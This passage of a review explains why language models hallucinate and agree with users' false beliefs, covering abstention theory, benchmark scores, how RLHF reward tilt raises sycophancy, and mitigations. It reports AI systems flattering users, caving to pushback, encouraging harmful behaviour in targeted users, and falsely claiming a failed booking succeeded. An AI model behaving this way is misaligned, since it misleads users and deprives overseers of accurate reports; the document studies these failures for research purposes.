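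In the third column, the stated rule carried no penalty and so told the models always to answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore replaced the filter with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The small gains in accuracy show that choosing between two attempts beats making one, but they are not evidence that a model can abstain without losing correct answers. When the filter made models abstain, it withheld some correct answers, because a model can be right in one attempt and wrong in the next.

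Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without any filter. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told to guess, so by default it had been abstaining on many questions that it could get right. Grok 4's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told the penalty. But none of the models adjusted enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the filter, which is worse than always abstaining.

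This demonstration used default settings and one kind of short question. The filter passes any mistake that a model makes consistently, and it doubles the number of answers the model has to generate. A more basic problem, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be. Even a model that follows stated penalties perfectly would still have to estimate the stakes of an ordinary question.

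### Truth against breadth

Other theoretical work examines whether a model can avoid false statements and still be able to make every true one. In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied a program that receives examples, one after another, from an unknown set K. The program is also given a list of candidate sets, possibly infinitely long, that includes K. After some finite time, it must output only new members of K. They proved that an algorithm can do this for any such list, but their algorithm gave up breadth, the ability to produce every member of K that it hasn't yet seen.

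For example, suppose K contains either every whole number or every whole number except one. A program can always output the number just above the largest it has seen. It might output the missing number early on, but once it has seen a larger number, it will never be wrong again. However, it will skip many smaller numbers that belong to K. To include them, it would have to decide whether a number it hasn't seen, say 4,817, is the missing one or just hasn't come up yet, and it can't determine that from any finite number of examples.

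In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that for most lists of candidates, no program from a large class that includes next-token predictors can achieve both breadth and freedom from errors, even with unlimited examples. This is because a program that achieved both would reveal exactly which set K is, and Gold and Angluin had already shown that examples alone can't reveal this for such lists. Allowing the program to miss a finite number of members doesn't help if its range of outputs must eventually stop changing.

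The conflict between breadth and avoiding hallucination is a matter of degree. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of breadth and hallucination rate, there is some list of candidates where a program can reach that combination but no stricter one. It is still unknown whether a program can gain breadth in other cases by accepting more errors.

The program can achieve both goals if it also sees examples labelled as not belonging to K. In the number example, one label marking 4,817 as outside the set would be enough. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining could supply such examples to language models. This feedback should help with errors that people can spot and label, but it won't cover the birthdays of people nobody has thought to ask about.

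OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues add that abstaining doesn't require a large model. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

This is a good reply to the claim that models must state falsehoods. It doesn't contradict the theorems about breadth, since a model that abstains gives up some true statements. Whether that loss matters depends on what the model would have got right. Declining to guess strangers' birthdays loses about one correct answer per 365 questions. But with a 50% confidence threshold, a model also withholds answers it would get right 40% of the time, which some users would want.

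### What current models do

The most detailed public figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The headline score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. In late 2025, only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13.

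Scores have risen a lot since then, even though Artificial Analysis has dropped questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first as of December 2026, with a score of 67 and 79% of questions answered correctly. That means it got about 12% wrong and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

The page also lists a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct. Claude Fable 5.2's figures imply a rate of about 57% (12 out of 21), so when it can't answer correctly, it guesses more often than not. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest rate at 4%, but its headline score is no higher than 64, which means its accuracy is at most about 66%. From these figures, Gemini 4 Carbon would be the better choice only for someone who considers a wrong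 answer at least 1.2 times as bad as a right answer is good. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The third lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, which fits Kalai and colleagues' point about Māori.

Recent releases suggest that developers can reduce guessing without losing much accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% in September 2026, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. But a newer model may know more, which could hide any accuracy lost by abstaining. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are closely related, so they give a cleaner comparison. The hallucination rate fell by 38 points from the first to the second, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Accuracy on the same test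 fell from 56% to 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. That is a much smaller loss than the 10 points Gemini 3 Pro lost on SimpleQA with the two-answer filter, although Google may have changed other things between the two versions.

Hallucination rates from different sources are hard to compare. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it first gave the model's rate as 4.2% and then changed it to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Artificial Analysis's rate of 51% is much higher, partly because it excludes every question the model answered correctly.

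At least one major leaderboard now rewards abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its overall index, and gives one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This is the sort of change that Kalai and colleagues asked for, but under this formula a strong model can lose points by giving one more correct answer. If a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9, it earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate of 12/21, or 10.04 in total. If it then answers one of the 9 correctly, it earns 8.0 for accuracy, but its hallucination rate rises to 12/20, which earns only 2.0, and the total falls to 10.0. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer doesn't have this problem.

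### Looking the answer up

AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, so it measures only what they have stored. A model that can search the web doesn't need to have memorized the one obituary that gives a birthday, as long as the search finds it. Retrieval therefore reduces the missing facts from those absent from the training data to those the model can't find. It could also reduce the losses from removing memorized text, since a model can look up the name of a company's chief executive after an edit has erased it. For the arithmetic that the curvature edit damaged, a calculator would help more than retrieval.

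Search will still leave some questions unanswered. Kalai and colleagues give the examples of unpublished birthdays and questions that are impossible to answer, and their summary for OpenAI adds questions too ambiguous to settle without asking the user. A model whose search finds nothing must still either guess or abstain, and a test that counts only correct answers still rewards guessing.

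## Why does training on human approval produce agreement with false beliefs?

A model can agree with a user's false belief even when it has the right answer stored or has just looked it up. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to analyse famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. The assistants frequently repeated the mistake, although each could name the right poet when asked. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief although it is false or unsound.

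*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when RLHF makes sycophancy more common. Sycophancy rises if answers that agree with a false belief tend to earn higher rewards than answers that correct it, which happens if raters prefer them. In the paper's tests, agreement earned the higher reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On the rest, optimising more strongly for reward made the model less sycophantic.

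### How rewards change the mix of answers

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does but aren't sure. Before RLHF, the model has some probability of giving each possible answer, and some of those answers agree with the user while others correct them. RLHF raises the average reward but charges for moving away from these starting probabilities. Shapira and colleagues write the weight of that charge as 1/β, so in this section a larger β means more optimisation pressure. (In the InstructGPT formula, β was the weight itself.)

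At the best compromise between reward and charge, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. The quantity r − (1/β) log(new/base) must therefore be the same for every answer, which gives

new probability = base probability × e^(βr) ÷ Z

Training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a weight, w = e^(βr). It then divides by Z, the average of w over the base model's answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

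Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them. The base model's rate of agreement is the average of A. After training, each answer counts in proportion to its weight, so the rate becomes the average of A × w divided by the average of w. Subtracting the old rate from the new one gives

change in agreement = (average of A × w − average of A × average of w) ÷ average of w

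The bracketed expression is the covariance of A and w under the base model. The average of w is positive, so agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive. The same result holds for any other property of an answer, such as its length or politeness.

If a is the base model's rate of agreement, and w₁ and w₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the formula becomes

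change in agreement = a(1 − a)(w₁ − w₀) ÷ average of w

Suppose 40% of the base model's answers agree with the user, and the average weights are 1.5 for agreeing answers and 1.0 for correcting ones. The overall average weight is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.2. Agreeing answers contribute 0.6 of that, so their share rises to 0.6/1.2, or 50%. The formula gives the same rise of 10 percentage points: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 1.2 = 0.1.

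A model that is very likely to correct a false belief hardly shifts, because its probability of agreeing, a, is small and a(1 − a) is therefore close to zero. With the same weights, a model that agrees 1% of the time ends up agreeing 1.5% of the time. To raise its rate from 1% to 50%, agreeing answers would need 99 times the weight of correcting ones.

Knowing the right answer prevents a model from agreeing with a false belief only if the model stays sure after the user disagrees. Assistants that could name the right poet could still agree with a user who named the wrong one. When Sharma and colleagues replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A model like that has a high rate of agreement even if it answers accurately when no one challenges it.

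### From raters' choices to reward tilt

The reward tilt on a prompt is the average reward of answers that agree with the user's false belief minus the average reward of answers that correct it. The tilt comes from mixed comparisons, in which a rater chooses between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Comparing two agreeing answers can show which is better written, but it can't raise the reward of agreeing answers as a group above that of correcting ones.

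A reward model turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred, and we can run this backwards. If raters choose the agreeing answer with probability P, its reward must be higher by ln(P/(1 − P)). For a reward model that fits the raters' choices exactly,

reward tilt = average, over mixed pairs, of ln( P/(1 − P) )

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, whichever two answers they see. The tilt is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With β = 1, agreeing answers get e^0.405 = 1.5 times the weight of correcting ones, which is the case worked out above. With the stronger optimisation of β = 5, they get 7.6 times the weight, and the raters' mild preference raises agreement from 40% to 84%.

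The reward model correctly predicts that 60% of raters will prefer the agreeing answer. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only make that estimate more precise. Sycophancy is therefore a failure of the training objective. Shapira and colleagues contrast it with training on an automatic checker, such as a proof checker, where a reward that favours wrong answers means that somebody specified the checker badly.

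The tilt can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, if 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the other 10% are so reckless that they win only 1%, agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall. But the reckless answers each contribute ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.6, while the others each contribute ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the average is about −0.09.

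Real raters may also be inconsistent in ways that no single score per answer can capture, for instance by preferring one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt is then at least

average of ln( P/(1 − P) ) − ε ÷ (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed comparisons, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the subtracted term is 0.22, so a 60% preference for agreement would still produce a positive tilt.

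When optimisation pressure is weak, the sign of the tilt determines whether agreement rises or falls, because the weight e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr and only average rewards matter. Under strong pressure, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can determine the direction instead. For example, if every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while one correcting answer in ten has a reward of 5 and the others have 0, the tilt is +0.5. If agreement starts at 40%, it rises to 41% at β = 0.1 but falls to 10% at β = 1, because the corrections with a reward of 5 receive most of the weight. Similarly, a few very persuasive agreeing answers can raise sycophancy on a prompt whose tilt is negative.

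### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues provided the first detailed evidence. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

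Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because they were the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the corrections explained the error, the reward model usually scored them higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

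Human raters also chose explained corrections more than half the time, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The misconceptions weren't the raters' own, and the raters couldn't look anything up, so their errors look more like failures to spot a false argument than a preference for flattery.

People seem to like being agreed with about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that other people had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.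 They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a larger study of preference data, found a weaker and less uniform effect. The researchers used a language model to grade how far answers in three human preference datasets endorsed the user's claims. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

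| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since a good answer should agree with a user who is right. But when users made invalid moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, still strongly favoured agreement. The Community Alignment annotators, who came from five countries, slightly favoured disagreement on such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends on the raters, the examples they see and the instructions they are given.

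They also point out that a reward model trained on many valid claims, where agreement is rewarded for good reasons, might learn to score agreement highly in general. Shapira and colleagues' theory leaves this out because it fits the reward on each prompt only to the raters' choices on that prompt. A real reward model has to generalise across prompts, so it could have a positive tilt on a false belief even if no rater ever preferred agreement with one.

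Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer an answer that agrees with a falsehood because it feels kinder or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture, but did not test, that if shared mistakes are important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Sharma and colleagues' raters hadn't written the prompts and still sometimes chose the falsehood, so using separate raters would not be enough to remove the problem.

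### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from the user, either by suggesting an answer or by challenging the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct the user. They then scored all 128 answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

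The agreeing answers received a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

They then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Like RLHF, this reweights the base model's answers. If U is the share of answers that score no higher than a given one, best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). With N = 32, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times as likely, and a middling one practically disappears. As with RLHF, agreement rises exactly when it covaries positively with the weight.

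Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by whether the tilt was positive or negative, and applied best-of-N to a different model from the one that had written the 128 answers. As N grew, the sycophancy rate rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative tilt. This is good evidence for the mechanism because they tested it on different answers from the ones they used to measure the tilt.

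The 30 to 40% figure is less certain. The two instructions probably produced answers that differed in tone as well as content, and a reward model may simply score an encouraging style higher. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts are also doubtful examples of a false belief. In one, the user suggests that the model's favourite colour is blue, and in another published template, the user suggests the correct answer. Companies often use much larger, private reward models, which may have a different bias.

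### The other 60 to 70%

On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correction, and optimising for the reward made the model more truthful. Training on approval can therefore make a model either more truthful or more sycophantic, depending on the prompt.

Training that favors agreement on only a minority of prompts can still make a model more sycophantic on average, but only if it favors agreement strongly enough on those prompts. Suppose the base model agrees 40% of the time on every prompt. On 35% of prompts, training gives agreeing answers 1.5 times the weight of correcting ones, and on the other 65% it gives correcting answers 1.5 times the weight of agreeing ones. Agreement rises to 50% on the first group and falls to about 31% on the second, so the overall rate drops from 40% to 37.5%. If agreeing answers instead get three times the weight on the first group, agreement there reaches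 67%, and the overall rate rises to about 43%.

Shapira and colleagues did find a higher overall rate in a public model after RLHF than in the version it started from, but that result comes from a single pair of models. Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects in Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the model gave increasingly biased feedback on work that users said they liked or disliked, and more often repeated users' mistakes about poems. But using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced both the repetition of mistakes and the adoption of wrong answers that users suggested. We would expect such mixed results if the tilt varies from prompt to prompt.

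The average can also fall while some users are harmed. Someone who uses a prompt with a positive tilt gets a worse answer than before, and the improvement on other prompts doesn't help them.

### Sycophancy without biased raters

Some sycophancy appears before any training on preferences. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a model began following answers suggested in the prompt within the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

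*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, on three tests of sycophancy. After learning to imitate example answers, the models were already about as sycophantic, on average, as the finished versions. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data deserve more of the blame and users' preferences deserve less.

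This is a good reason not to attribute all sycophancy to RLHF, but it is only indirect evidence about human approval, because AI systems rather than human raters produced the preference pairs for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The theory also predicts that sycophancy will rise on some prompts and fall on others, and an average over a whole test can hide this.

OLMo 3 changed much more on a different test. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

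The preference data contained no examples of this behaviour. In half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from the large model Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The large model wrote better answers but was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user. OLMo 3 was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In effect, DPO rewards whatever makes an answer more typical of the preferred source than of the rejected one, which here included giving in.

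Blank and colleagues checked this by swapping the labels. When they trained only on pairs from the two Qwen models, the trained model gave in 35% of the time. When they marked the small model's answers as preferred, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of source models, the ratio of their sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) searched the same data with language-model judges and measurements of the model's internal activity, and also found almost no visible sign of sycophancy.

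The covariance result can still describe this case because it doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. But Shapira and colleagues' account of biased raters covers only one of several sources of reward tilt, and it doesn't apply here because nobody had preferred agreement to correction.

An AI judge can also reward agreement with false beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers selected 20 qualities that were likely to have this effect, and trained a small model to score well on rules that either emphasised or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasised rules and 36.9% with the suppressed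 ones. The effect was small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 qualities.

### When users do the rating

Paid raters usually have no stake in the questions whose answers they judge. Developers can also train on feedback from users, who may be asking about their own marriage or business plan. OpenAI used such feedback to train the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

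This could happen because the tilt of a combined reward is the weighted sum of the separate tilts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward has a weight of 1 and scores corrections 0.5 higher on some prompt, while user feedback scores agreement 1.0 higher. If user feedback has a weight of 0.3, the total tilt towards agreement is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, and training favours the correction. At a weight of 0.6, the total is +0.1, and training favours agreement. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

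OpenAI's checks before launch also relied heavily on approval. It tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. Two days after the rollout finished, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

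Training on user feedback can also produce harm that is much harder to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage it. In another, the model tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

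In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. The covariance result explains why the other 98% didn't prevent this. It applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes a description of the user. If the reward favours encouragement for one kind of user, training increases encouragement for that kind of user, whatever it does for everyone else.

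Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little or no change in these models. When only 2% of users were affected, the tests showed no difference from the original model. Williams and colleagues used ratings from another language model rather than from real users, so their experiments show what such training can do, but not how often it does so in practice.

### How sycophantic current assistants are

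The best public figures on real conversations come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic used a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to assess whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

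By this standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations. The rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. Relationship conversations were 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

Here too, the rate was higher when people pushed back against Claude's answer (18%) than when they didn't (9%). People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Anthropic has since trained newer models on invented conversations of this kind. In a deliberately difficult test of relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the rate of its predecessor.

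These rates cover only Claude's users and come from an automatic judge that can make mistakes. They also measure something broader than agreement with a false belief, since many questions about relationships or religion have no answer that anyone can check.

Tests designed to provoke sycophancy produce a much wider range of rates. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. The forum's members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but on average the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with prompts written to invite unwarranted agreement, and the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Putting a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points.

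## Can sycophancy be reduced without making the model less useful?

A model that ignored its users' opinions would never be sycophantic, but it would be less useful, because users are often right. Someone who says that a bridge has closed, or that a doctor has ruled out a diagnosis, may know something the model doesn't. How much the model changes its answer should therefore depend on how sure it was and how reliable the user is likely to be.

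Bayes' rule tells us how far a model should move toward a user's answer if we know how confident the model was and how reliable the user is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model gives A a probability of 90%, and the user says B. If people like this user are right 75% of the time, they are three times as likely to say B when B is true as when A is true. The odds on A fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%, so the model should keep its answer but sound less certain. Switching to B would be sycophantic. If such people are right 95% of the time, the odds on A fall to 9:19, a probability of 32%, and it would be stubborn for the model not to switch.

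Too much agreement also misleads users who reason well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who follows Bayes' rule but treats a chatbot's replies as independent evidence, not realizing that the chatbot bases them on the user's own hypothesis. Each such user becomes more certain, but on average they get no closer to the truth. For example, a user who is 70% confident and thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time will be 90% confident after it agrees. If the chatbot would have agreed with anything, the user should have stayed at 70%.

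### Measuring against Bayes' rule

Most tests of sycophancy count how often a model changes its answer, or how often it changes to a wrong one. Neither count shows whether the change was reasonable given what the model knew. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compare a model's probabilities with one another instead. They ask the model how likely an outcome X is, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to X after seeing E:

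P*(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) ÷ [ P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X)) ]

They compare this with the probability the model states when the prompt contains no opinion, when a named third person predicts X, and when the user predicts X. If the user's opinion changes that probability more than the third person's does, the extra change is a response to whose opinion it is.

All six models in the main comparison moved further towards X when the user predicted it. The extra movement would turn a probability of 50% into 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 65% for Llama 3.2 3B. But much of the total movement was not specific to the user. In GPT-4o-mini, a third person's opinion produced about four-fifths of the shift that the user's did.

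The user's opinion made some of Llama 3.2 3B's probability estimates worse and others better. When the model had already overreacted to the evidence, the opinion raised its typical error by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it had underreacted, the opinion lowered the error by 0.09. Only the size of the increase is informative, since pushing an estimate further up must make it worse if it was already too high. Atwell and colleagues don't count the decrease as an improvement in reasoning, because the model gets closer to the right probability for the wrong reason.

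This method works for moral and cultural questions that have no agreed answer, but it tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, and a consistent model can still be wrong. The formula also includes the evidence E but not the user's opinion, so it gives that opinion no weight. The comparison with a third person partly makes up for this.

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B to give estimates closer to P*. Training the model to imitate its own most consistent answers removed about 90% of the user's extra influence, but made the model follow third persons much more. When the researchers averaged five answers to each question, the user's opinion moved the trained model more than it moved the original. A second method, which rewarded the more consistent of two estimates, reduced the user's total influence by both measures. These results come from a very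 small model, so larger ones may respond differently.

### Models that resist everyone

A developer can make a model less sycophantic by making it harder to persuade, but the model may then reject good corrections too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested whether this happens. The researchers gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions, along with a claim that a particular answer was right, and varied who made the claim.

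The models followed false claims from many sources. They followed the user slightly more often than an unspecified third party but much less often than an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer.

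Telling the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see their answers made little difference. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that models are sycophantic about facts mostly because they give a user's claim too much weight as evidence, and less because they seek approval. That describes the models' behavior well, but training on approval could still be a cause, because it could create a general habit of deferring that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

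The researchers then compared how often models accepted suggestions from users and from sources described as reliable. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the users' suggestions and 27% of those from reliable sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 is far less sycophantic by the usual measure, but it was also worse at distinguishing good evidence from weak evidence, because a reliable source raised its rate by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.

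Differences between models may have other explanations, such as how confident each was in its first answer. Comparing the same model before and after a change avoids that problem. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less likely to accept answers from reliable sources. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, had the same effect. The decline in deference to users was closely correlated with the decline in acceptance of reliable sources, at 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in two smaller open ones.

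Sycophancy and accepting corrections also share some of the same parameters. For each parameter w in the open models, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad estimated how much the loss on sycophantic answers would rise if they set w to zero, using the approximation −w × ∂loss/∂w. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the models' billions of parameters to zero, sparing those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and new kinds of pressure, and scores on general tests changed little. But the models accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even though no such examples had influenced the choice of parameters.

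When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from outside sources, they found about a third of the same 1,000 parameters. Searches for sycophancy that used different examples shared 70 to 85%. This is evidence that the two behaviours are partly entangled. General tests would have missed the damage. The experiments used prompts, steering and deletion, but the researchers expect that separating the behaviours will take targeted training, which they didn't try.

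### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Another approach is to correct the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues, whose work on RLHF traced rising sycophancy to reward tilt, derive the smallest change that stops the rise. On prompts containing a false belief, the developer replaces the reward r with

r − λA, where λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)

As before, A is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and β is the optimisation pressure. The terms m₁ and m₀ are the average values of the weight e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers before RLHF. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already shifts the model towards correction, and λ is set to zero.

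The formula works because subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies its weight by e^(−βλ). In the earlier example, average weights of 1.5 for agreeing answers and 1.0 for the others raised agreement from 40% to 50%, so λ is ln(1.5)/β, or about 0.405/β. This penalty divides the weights of agreeing answers by 1.5, so their average falls to 1.0 and agreement returns to 40%.

The penalty treats all agreeing answers alike and all correcting answers alike, so it doesn't change the relative probabilities within either group. If RLHF has made a clear correction twice as likely as a rambling one, it stays twice as likely. Of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this penalty keeps the model closest to the ordinary RLHF model, as measured by the KL divergence used in RLHF.

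The correction only prevents RLHF from increasing sycophancy. A model that agreed with a false belief 40% of the time before RLHF will still do so afterwards, and some sycophancy appears well before that stage. A developer could lower the rate by choosing a larger penalty. Doubling λ in the example would reduce agreement to about 31%, but it would also move the model further from the one that RLHF would otherwise produce.

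Calculating a separate λ for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single λ that stops agreement from rising on average. This can leave some users unprotected. In the earlier example, overall agreement fell slightly, so this λ would be zero, even though agreement had risen to 50% on the 35% of prompts where training favoured it.

Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar penalty in 2024. Shapira and colleagues report that, in that earlier work, subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers. Such a measure can come from a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity.

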